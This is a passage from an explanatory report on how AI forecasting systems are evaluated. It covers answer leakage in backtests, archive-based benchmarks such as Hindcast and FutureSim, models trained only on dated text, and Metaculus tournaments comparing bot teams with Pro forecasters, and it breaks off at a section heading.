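The researchers also measured how leaked pages affect forecasts. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 after reading different selections of pages. For each question, Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The questions all postdated the model's cutoff, so its training data shouldn't have contained the answers.

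| What the model read | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.244 |
| Pages with no relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Giving the model about five pages that leaked the answer more than halved its Brier score (lower is better), while giving it more than seventy clean pages made almost no difference. The score was slightly worse with only the leaked pages than with both kinds. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the additional pages helped the model confirm what it had read and avoid relying on one misleading snippet.

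This experiment is close to a worst case, because every question had a known leak and the model didn't have to pick out the leaked pages from dozens of others. To estimate the effect on a whole backtest roughly, suppose that the full improvement of 0.134 applies to the 41% of questions with a direct leak on Google, and that the rest don't improve. The average Brier score would then fall by about 0.055. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* cites a score of 0.179 for one of the stronger systems of 2024, built by Halawi and colleagues, against 0.149 for the crowd. Half of the estimated fall would almost close a gap of this size.

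The risk is greatest when the outcome is already in the news by the time of the test. FutureSearch objected to a 2024 study by Hsieh and colleagues for this reason. The questions resolved within two weeks of April 15, 2024, and the study compared Manifold's prices on that day with forecasts the model made at an unspecified later date. The study relied only on Google's date filter to keep the results out of the model's searches.

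Even if every page is unchanged since its publication, later events may influence which pages a search returns. Google ranks pages from 2018 with its current software, which reflects what people became interested in later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. The second was about how the Electoral College works, which had no obvious connection with January 6 until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" brought up conflict in the Middle East, while one for "June 18", with the same date limit, gave unremarkable results.

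Paleka and colleagues present this as a strong hypothesis. Confirming it would require knowing what Google returned for the same searches at the time. If they are right, checking page dates more carefully won't help.

Another partial remedy is to have a model read the search results and discard any page that contains later information. Some leaks will get through, and discarding pages also creates a new bias. Suppose an article in March predicted that a merger would fail, and the newspaper updated it in June when the merger went through. A forecaster in March might have read the original and been misled. In the backtest, the filter discards the updated page, so the forecasting model never sees the misleading prediction and its score comes out too high.

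Testers can also restrict the search to Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates. They can use a simple keyword search to avoid ranking with hindsight, although the pages it finds will be less useful. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the outcome, but they didn't test how well this works.

### Questions that give away their own answers

A backtest can leak the answer even if the model has no search engine and has never read about the outcome. For example, a tester in 2025 could use a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because she died in 2022 and the answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if she were still alive in 2025, the question would still be open and the tester couldn't use it. A model that realizes it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore answer No without knowing anything about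 her health.

A model can use the same reasoning to answer questions about whether something will happen before a distant deadline. Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could only have resolved so early if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

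Questions that reveal their own answers can inflate a system's results, but the effect is fairly small. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.179 and would do about equally well on these questions if their answers were hidden. If it answers them perfectly instead, its overall score improves by about 0.007 when they make up 3.8% of the set, and by 0.018 when they make up 10%. Both percentages are minimums, so the effect could be larger. The human crowd gets no such benefit because it forecast while the questions were open.

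This leak is also the easiest to fix. The tester should keep a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by now, which usually means that its deadline has passed. However, a backtest can then include few long-range questions.

Questions that researchers write after the event have a different problem. Forecasting sites don't supply enough questions, so some researchers use a language model to generate more from news articles. But the news mostly covers things that happened. It will mention that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but usually not that schools in Washington are staying open. A 2025 question set by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on one particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, and a sensible forecaster would say No. A forecaster that knew how the researchers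 had written the questions would say Yes.

Paleka and colleagues tested how well the answers to such questions can be predicted from their wording alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021 that predates the events, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. Classifiers of this kind reached over 80% accuracy on Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy was only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

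These figures measure how much a program trained on similar questions can infer about the answer from the wording. A language model without that training may infer less, so we can't tell from the test how much any published forecaster gained from the wording.

Some researchers try to balance their sets by slightly altering questions so that the opposite answer is correct. Paleka and colleagues found that the resulting questions are still too specific. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in Dai and colleagues' set are ones nobody would have asked beforehand, though they admit this estimate is subjective.

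Other questions never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, the press soon stops covering it, so a question generator working from news articles is unlikely to ask about the company's revenue later that year. In 2024 that would have been a reasonable question, and forecasters who expected the company to survive would have got it wrong.

### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

A public dispute over leaks from training and search began in September 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* introduced FiveThirtyNine, a fairly simple bot that used GPT-4o and a news search. In a backtest on 177 events from Metaculus, it favored the correct outcome 87.7% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the crowd. Phan and colleagues titled the technical report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*.

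The difference of 0.7 percentage points is about one event out of 177. Accuracy is also a cruder measure than the Brier score. FutureSearch objected that the bot beat the crowd only after Phan and colleagues had adjusted its raw forecasts, and suggested that the human forecasts should be adjusted in the same way for a fair comparison.

Critics also doubted that the bot had worked without later information. Phan and colleagues relied on the search engine's date cutoff, but a commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, an online discussion of the announcement, was concerned that search engines can't reliably exclude recent events. The researchers also filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, though such a filter misses some leaks.

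Danny Halawi, who led the other 2024 study, raised a problem with GPT-4o's training data. The backtest assumed that the data included nothing after October 2023. But it included the news that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the House at the end of that month, which was the answer to a Metaculus question.

Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions that had opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, while the crowd scored 0.141. FutureSearch cited this as a failure to replicate the original result. It also declared a conflict of interest, since a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would have made much of its work obsolete.

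The rerun is strong evidence that the bot couldn't generally match the crowd. It is weaker evidence that leaks produced the original result, because it used different questions and the original figures, 87.7% and 87.0%, are accuracies, which can't be compared directly with Brier scores.

Paleka and colleagues also concede that they have no proof that the flaws they found would lower any forecaster's claimed performance. They argue that the systems *could* have benefited from leaks, and that this alone makes the results hard to trust. El Lahib, Li and their colleagues made this argument considerably stronger in 2026, when they found that later information can greatly improve a model's scores, while FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd was less than one percentage point of accuracy. But they tested other models on other questions, so it is still unknown how much of FiveThirtyNine's original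 score came from leaks.

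## Can a test on past questions be made safe from leaks?

Researchers have two main ways to reduce leaks in backtests. They can restrict the model's searches to a stored archive instead of today's web, or they can train a model only on text from before a chosen date. A stored archive doesn't remove outcomes from the model's training data, and a model trained on old text can still find the answer on an updated web page. Neither method helps if whoever chose the questions already knew the outcomes.

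### Freezing the search: Hindcast

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, replayed resolved Polymarket markets against an archive of the discussion site Reddit. They built the test in five steps:

1. They took monthly copies of 20 Reddit forums from January 2024 to January 2026 and dropped very short or unpopular posts. About 18.3 million posts and comments remained.
2. They set a cutoff for each market, either the day before it closed or January 31, 2026, whichever came first. The database returns only posts written before the cutoff.
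3. From 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No, they kept those where Reddit strongly supported the eventual outcome. They then picked 216 of these, with 106 Yes and 110 No.
4. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, forecast each market without any search and again after up to three rounds of searching the archive.
5. They ran everything five times and averaged the scores.

Searching the archive lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179, and had the best final score. The exception was a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, whose score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues think its long chains of reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

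Without search, only three of the nine models did better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that the models didn't remember many outcomes.

Search hurt most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week. Nearly all resolved No, and without search the models stayed close to that base rate and were usually right. When they searched, they found fans excited about the song and counted that as evidence for Yes. Search helped most on sports and awards questions, where people on Reddit discuss concrete facts in the weeks before the event.

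A better Brier score also didn't always mean more correct answers. With search, Llama-3.1-8B changed 64 answers from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong, yet its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it was less confident when it was wrong.

### Hindcast's test by market age

Ye and colleagues also ran two of the models with cutoffs at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time between a market's opening and its resolution. These were the Brier scores:

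| Cutoff | Qwen3-8B, no search | Qwen3-8B, with search | Ministral-8B, no search | Ministral-8B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.256 | 0.216 | 0.278 | 0.244 |
| 50% | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.280 | 0.242 |
| 75% | 0.264 | 0.224 | 0.281 | 0.249 |
| 100% | 0.259 | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.244 |

The results are nearly flat. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models get most of the benefit of searching long before a market closes. This would be encouraging for fresh questions, but a model that can't make good use of new evidence would also produce flat results. The human crowd on Good Judgment Open, by contrast, became much more accurate in the last quarter of a question's life.

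The flatness may also come partly from the archive, which ends on January 31, 2026, before most of the markets closed. For a market that ran from January 1 to March 1, the cutoffs at 75% and 100% of its life both fall after the archive ends, so the model would get the same posts at both.

The test doesn't show how the models compare with a crowd that has only just started forecasting either. Its earliest cutoff is a quarter of the way through a market, which is day 15 of a 60-day market. Hindcast also includes the market price at each cutoff, but Ye and colleagues don't report a Brier score for those prices.

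### Choosing questions by their outcomes

The most serious problem with Hindcast is its third step, the selection of questions. Suppose Reddit users confidently predict the winners of two matches and get only one right. Hindcast keeps the match they got right and drops the other, so a model that simply copies Reddit's predictions will look better than it would on both matches.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) also object, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, that the set favors questions its archive already answers. The cutoff still keeps later posts from the models, so this isn't a leak through search. But favoring such questions probably exaggerates how much search would help on ordinary ones.

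Balancing the outcomes also makes scores hard to compare with other tests. In the original pool, 83% of markets resolved No, so a constant forecast of 17% would have scored 0.14. On the balanced set, no constant forecast does better than about 0.25.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Hindcast is therefore good evidence that a strict search cutoff is practical, but weak evidence about how well current models forecast.

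### Replaying the news in order: FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses news instead of Reddit and lets time pass during the test. The model starts on December 24, 2025, with 7.12 million stored articles and 330 open questions. It can search the articles, submit forecasts and move to the next day, when new articles arrive and some questions resolve. The simulation runs to late March 2026. The software blocks access to the web and to every article dated after the simulated day.

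The questions have no list of options. To forecast who will be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, for example, a model has to come up with the candidates and give each a probability. This makes accuracy figures much lower than on yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.5 did best, and its top choice was right 25% of the time. Several other models scored worse than if they had made no forecasts, because the scoring rule penalizes confident wrong answers.

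FutureSim differs from Hindcast on how much later news helps. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 17.9% when no new articles arrived after the first day and 24.8% when they did. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due, it reached 31.2%. Some of that last gain may come from considering one question at a time, or from having no earlier forecasts to anchor on. Still, a capable model did better with later news, so it should update its forecast after a question opens.

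Goel and colleagues compared the models with Polymarket on too few questions to show whether the models or the market forecast better. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese presidential runoff, but did much worse on the Grammys and a British parliamentary election.

The questions still depend on later events because Goel and colleagues generated them from Al Jazeera articles that contained the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by often predicting outcomes like "no new appointment", which are rarely right when the questions come from reports of appointments.

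### Searching more than an archive

An archive also makes the test artificially harder, since the model can find only what the archive contains. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes an alternative, in which the model searches the live web through a filter that blocks later pages and pages that reveal the answer. Wang and colleagues object that the filter has access to the answer. In one case it blocked a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. Removing correct predictions makes the test unfairly hard.

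Wang and colleagues' own test, FABench, combines about 20 million archived news pages with live web pages. A separate model screens the live pages for information from after the forecast date, without seeing the question or the answer. The researchers asked eight recent models 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score, converted from the index they report, was 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both sources. Most of the improvement came from pages saved before the forecast date, so leakage is unlikely to explain it.

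On 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the leading models did about as well as the market price from one minute before the cutoff. This test compares current models with the market at the same moment, but the sample is small, many of the markets had little trading, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benchmark's questions were written with outcomes visible.

Even this setup can't remove what a model learned in training. Claude Opus 5.5 had the latest stated cutoff of the eight, June 2026, and the best score without search. Its training data may have included more news from June, which is a legitimate advantage. But stated cutoffs aren't guaranteed to be accurate, so the data could also have included a few outcomes from July.

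### Training only on dated text

To stop models from answering past questions from memory, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may have been written much earlier, but it can't contain a record of what happened in 2016.

The models then needed examples of how to follow instructions, which could have reintroduced later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write about 60,000 questions and answers for each cutoff year. That model could use only words from a source document of the right date, plus connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded any example that broke this rule.

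They checked the result by measuring how well each model predicted the wording of news headlines from different years. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse for headlines after 2020, as they should if it hadn't seen later text.

These models make it possible to measure leakage directly. Yan and colleagues had them rate 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. Let $s^f$ be the rating from a model trained only up to the year before the headline, and $s^b$ the rating from the 2024 model, which may have seen what happened next. They then fitted the next day's share return $r$ to both:

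$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2 (s^b - s^f) + \text{company and date effects} + \varepsilon$$

$\beta_2$ was clearly positive; it would have been about zero if the 2024 model had no useful extra knowledge. A one-standard-deviation larger difference between the two ratings was associated with a next-day return 0.26 percentage points higher. The 2024 model also does slightly better on general language tests, so some of the effect might come from greater ability, but Yan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result.

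This repair produces a much weaker forecaster. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters and score about 24% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports dated models of up to 4 billion parameters that approach Gemma-3-4B in language comprehension and common-sense reasoning. But in Hindcast, Gemma-3-4B itself scored 0.297 without search and 0.262 with it, both worse than always answering 50%. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduced an earlier family with cutoffs back to 1999, also reports that the time limit reduces performance.

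Training text selected by date can also contain facts from after the cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger, 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Daily Pac's *meet talkie 1930 13b open weight llm* (2026), an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one still has some about the Second World War. Misdated documents and modern introductions to old books can add such facts to the training text.

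Dated models are therefore more useful for measuring leakage than for measuring how well the best models forecast. Backtesting a strong current model requires questions that resolve after its release, search results saved at the time, and a method of choosing questions without regard to their outcomes. Meeting all three conditions takes almost as much planning as a live test.

### A protocol for fresh questions

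Tao, Li and Fan (2026) show in *ForecastGym* that saving the evidence in advance is affordable. Every two days, starting on September 14, 2026, they used four search services to look for news on 150 open Polymarket and Kalshi questions, and stored the results with the market price. The searches cost about $130. Once the outcomes were known, models could read the stored results in order and forecast as if it were still September.

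When Tao and colleagues later repeated some of the searches with a date filter, one service returned results that made the outcome almost explicit for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with the results saved from the original searches.

With the saved evidence, all four models in the main comparison did worse than the market. Their Brier scores at the last saved date ranged from 0.217 to 0.244, against 0.176 for the market price at the same moment. The models' scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached, as in Hindcast. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger gaps mostly to public information that the searches missed.

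ForecastGym chose questions that would close within two weeks, however recently they had opened, so it doesn't test forecasts at opening. A few changes would adapt it to fresh questions:

1. **Choose the questions as they open.** Use a rule fixed in advance, and keep questions that turn out to attract few forecasters.
2. **Forecast immediately.** Hide any market price or crowd forecast from the model. Store its probability, its exact version, the prompt and everything it read, with a timestamp that nobody can change later.
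3. **Record the crowd at the same moment.** Store the aggregate and the number of forecasters, or the market's price, trading volume and gap between buying and selling prices. If hardly anyone has answered, recruit people to forecast straight away.
4. **Repeat on a fixed schedule.** Record both the crowd and a new model forecast after, say, a day, a week and a month. If a recording fails, mark it as missing and don't reconstruct it.
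5. **Score every stored forecast.** Compare the model and the crowd on the same questions, both at the same moment and with the crowd's later forecasts.

A final comparison should wait until every deadline in the batch has passed. A question with a distant deadline usually resolves early only if the answer is Yes, as with the backtest question about a civil war in Sudan, so scoring only the resolved questions would favor whichever forecaster tends to give higher probabilities.

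## How do models do in live tournaments when human forecasts are hidden?

Metaculus has run live tests roughly along these lines since the third quarter of 2024. Bots answer new questions whose outcomes don't exist yet, and a group of Pro forecasters privately answers some of the same ones. Metaculus called the series AI Benchmarking until early 2026 and now calls it FutureEval. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the main tournament offers $50,000 in prizes every four months, and a $1,000 tournament every two weeks gives bot makers quicker feedback.

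### How fresh the questions are

In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours. Ten Pros answered about a third of these, chosen roughly at random. The Pros had three days to forecast, the bots had the final hour and a half, and Metaculus scored the forecasts at the close. In the second quarter of 2025, it had given the bots two hours and the Pros two days.

A bot therefore has at most 90 minutes to forecast a question, while the question is still very new. The human forecasts are slightly more mature. Both sides forecast only a few months ahead, since the spring tournament ran from January 7 to April 15 and its questions resolved by the end of May.

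Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them, and hid the bots' forecasts from the Pros. But bots may still have had access to other human forecasts. For example, one question was about whether OpenAI would file for a stock listing by March 15. Prediction markets also cover that event, so a bot searching the web could find a market price. The Pros could look up the same price, so this doesn't obviously favor either side, but it might make their forecasts more alike and narrow the gap in accuracy between them.

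### How Metaculus picks and combines the teams

The main comparison is between a team of ten bots and the team of ten Pros. Metaculus scores each bot by how much better its forecasts were than the other entrants' on questions the Pros didn't get, then picks the ten bots with the highest total scores. Picking them on the shared questions would be unfair to the Pros, because with 173 bots, some will do well on any set of questions by luck.

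In spring, the rule kept a bot called cassi off the team. Cassi came fourth among the bots on the Pros' questions and sixth in the whole tournament, but its results on the other questions weren't good enough.

On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, it averages the members' distributions.

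### Results by season

Metaculus reports the bot team's head-to-head score, in which zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
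| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on the published p-value. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its comparisons with Pros don't include that season.

If the Pros gave 70% to the outcome that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 would mean they gave it about 69%.

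The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. In spring 2026, bots with 90 minutes per question came close to matching ten of Metaculus's best forecasters, who had three days. This is the best evidence so far that an early automated forecast can be about as good as a careful human one.

Some well-known summaries predate this result. In May 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that the Pros had won every comparison by a large margin. The spring results came out on September 2, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

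### Why a small gap isn't proof of equality

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' 0.26-point lead, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. A very small or noisy test could give a high p-value even if one team were much better.

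The summer gap was smaller than the spring gap but measured less precisely. The summer p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer confidence interval includes both a six-point lead for the Pros and a six-point lead for the bots.

To show that two teams are practically equal, you have to choose in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of five points, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail; both would fail with a limit of two points. If the Pros' true lead were the 1.25 points measured in spring and the noise stayed the same, it would take about 850 shared questions, or more than eight seasons' worth, for that lead to reach two standard errors.

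A single question can also change a season's result a lot. Metaculus lists among the bots' biggest wins a question on whether one of its own bots would reach the top 100 of a human tournament in early 2025. The Pros gave this a 0.7% chance, the bots gave it 81%, and it happened. The bots' head-to-head score on that question works out to +475, enough to raise the average over 99 questions by almost five points. Yet the bots' forecast wasn't especially well informed. The Pros knew that Metaculus's bots ranked 277th and 299th at the time, while the forecasting bots had failed to find those rankings and were optimistic about AI progress.

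In spring 2026 the Pros had the better score on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Winning more questions doesn't necessarily make the Pros more accurate, since a more confident side often wins by a little and loses by a lot, like the Pro at 80% in the earlier example.

### What changed after mid-2025

The gap didn't close because Metaculus asked easier kinds of question. These are the bot team's scores by question type:

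| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |

The bots improved on all three question types. Multiple-choice questions, their weakest type, fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99, but the 2025 score would still have been about −18.7 with the spring mix. Each type has few questions, so the differences between the rows of the table are uncertain.

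The bots' lead on numeric questions may not accurately reflect their forecasting skill. Some questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, can only have whole-number answers. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raises their score without any better idea of the answer. Human forecasters can't easily do the same because they enter their distributions by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. Another flaw worked against the bots in 2025, when the prompt for Metaculus's template bots left out the upper and lower limits of numeric questions. Three of those bots were on that season's team of ten.

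Better models probably explain much of this. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 was clearly the best model in Metaculus's tests, but its cost kept most entrants from using it. In spring 2026 Metaculus surveyed the bot makers, and the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

The lack of visible progress against the Pros during the first year is harder to explain, because the bots do seem to have improved in that time. Metaculus's template bot, which ran GPT-4o with a nearly unchanged prompt, fell from 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. Some of that fall may reflect the model's aging knowledge, and the number of entrants also changed, but much of it probably came from stronger competition. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, so the numeric and multiple-choice questions added in 2025 may have hidden the improvement.

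The Pros may have improved too. Those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. But they do have access to these tools, so the human benchmark isn't entirely free of AI.

### Individual rankings

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros still did, and two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished just above the remaining Pro. Wilson reports that in summer the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

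Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring, but the gap between the Pro and bot teams was only 1.25 points, partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros had already read one another's forecasts, so combining theirs probably added less.

The rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answered, because Metaculus orders them by total score. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. The confidence interval for its average ran from 11 to 35, so its true average could be well below or well above the Pros' scores. With dozens of individual entrants, some will be ranked in the wrong order by chance, so the team comparison is more reliable.

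### Why ten bots do better than 274

In summer 2026, the median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while that of the top ten scored −0.26. A score of −12 corresponds to giving about 62% to an outcome that the Pros gave 70%. The pattern was the same in spring, when teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, larger teams did worse, and the decline leveled off at around 50 bots.

Adding weaker bots can make the median forecast worse, even though adding people to a human crowd usually helps or at least does little harm. The simple formula for the benefit of averaging assumes that all the forecasters are equally good. If ten excellent bots put an event at 85% and 264 weaker ones put it close to 60%, the median is close to 60% and the excellent bots have almost no influence on it.

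Another problem is that averaging can't remove errors the bots share. More than a third of the bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own, and these shared a prompt and mostly used the same news service.

Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots with complementary skills instead of adding more of the best-ranked ones. In spring, a team of four did best, though the differences among teams of ten or fewer were too small to be meaningful.

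### Plain models against specialised systems

Metaculus's template bots show how well a model forecasts without a specialised system around it. One of them won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, before the second-place finish and the drop to 18th described earlier. Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which none made the top ten.

The fall 2025 tournament provides the most direct estimate of what a specialised system adds. The top five specialised bots running GPT-5 beat the template bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimated that new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the specialised systems added as much as roughly nine months of progress in the underlying models.

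Part of the spring gap may have come from the choice of model. Metaculus didn't change its template bots during the season, while other makers could switch to newer models. Nine of the ten highest-placed survey respondents ended up using GPT-5.4, whereas the best template bot ran GPT-5.1. The newest version isn't always best, though. Among the template bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3, GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the much older o3 scored 8.5, with overlapping confidence intervals.

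The winning bots do more work on each question than the others. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won in spring, runs several news and research services in parallel. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question and has a model read them. In the fall 2025 survey, prize winners used about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question.

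It isn't clear which of these features cause the better results. Metaculus tested 33 features in its spring survey, and none had a statistically significant relationship with the scores after correcting for the number of tests. Mistakes also matter a lot. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entry, reported that the bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error with units, and about 150 by missing ten questions.

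Forecasters disagree about when plain models will catch up with the Pros. In May 2026, Metaculus extended the trend for its template bots in a straight line and projected that they would catch up around June 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that plain models were only about six months behind the specialised ones and expected them to match top humans by the end of 2026. Metaculus's leaderboard may be slow to show which forecast is right, because Metaculus adds a model only after it has made enough forecasts for a comparison.

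### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete directly, with Metaculus (2026) releasing a new batch of topical questions each week. Metaculus's template bots have had the following results:

| Cup | Model | Place among all entrants | Place among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
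| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The plain bot ranked somewhat below the middle among regular participants. It came 33rd out of 1,130 overall, but most entrants answered too few questions to have a realistic chance.

Specialised systems have done much better. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, the bot laertes led the unfinished summer Cup with 661 points. Two humans followed with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places at that point.

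These results are weaker evidence than those from the tournaments with hidden Pro forecasts. The spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and the August standings were provisional. A bot's results can also vary a lot. Laertes had been on the spring bot team but finished outside the top 20 on the questions shared with the Pros.

Entrants in the spring and summer Cups may have been able to see the crowd's forecast. Metaculus normally reveals it after a few days, but it is unclear whether it did so in these Cups. If it did, bots and people could have started from the crowd's forecast, and a bot's high place wouldn't show that it could have done as well before the crowd had formed a view.

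De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cups to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems equal the best humans. But a year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, and explains the change of mind by saying that a model can do a week of de Neufville's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

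Alexander goes further and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. For the Cup, Alexander relies on a September 16, 2026, Economist article about AI beating some of the best human forecasters. The article's claim is compatible with the summer standings, since beating some of the best forecasters is easier than beating them as a group.

### What ten Pros can tell us about a large crowd

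The Pro team is small, but most of the benefit from averaging comes from the first ten or so forecasters, and the Pros are individually much better than typical Metaculus users. So a system that matches the Pros on a new question would probably do at least as well as a large public crowd forecasting at the same time.

The tournament doesn't test whether a bot's early forecast is as good as the crowd's forecast a month later, so the result doesn't extend to that later crowd. By then, the crowd will have more recent news and perhaps a member who knows how a particular court schedules its hearings.

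Metaculus compares models with its Community Prediction, an aggregate of the crowd's forecasts. This is a strong benchmark because, treated as a single forecaster, it has ranked in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016.

The comparison uses a skill score on which GPT-4o is set to zero and a point is worth roughly as much as in the tournaments. In mid-2026 the best plain model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 19.5. The Pros apparently scored 36.0 and the Community Prediction 22.4. These figures are consistent with what Metaculus said in May, that the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros and close to the community.

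By this measure, a plain model was still about three points behind the crowd. A specialised system with an advantage of 5 to 11 points over a plain model, as in fall 2025, would be ahead of the crowd, but that is an extrapolation from two different sets of questions. Metaculus also calculates the human benchmarks as running averages over every question that both people and bots answered. These averages combine questions that have a handful of forecasts with questions that have hundreds, so they can't show how old or how large a crowd must be before it overtakes the model.

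## Have models matched superforecasters on ForecastBench?

ForecastBench is a live test that has far more questions than FutureEval and compares models with superforecasters instead of Metaculus's Pros. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, concluded in July 2026 that several AI systems had likely matched the superforecasters. That is probably right, but the superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and today's systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was.

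### How a round works

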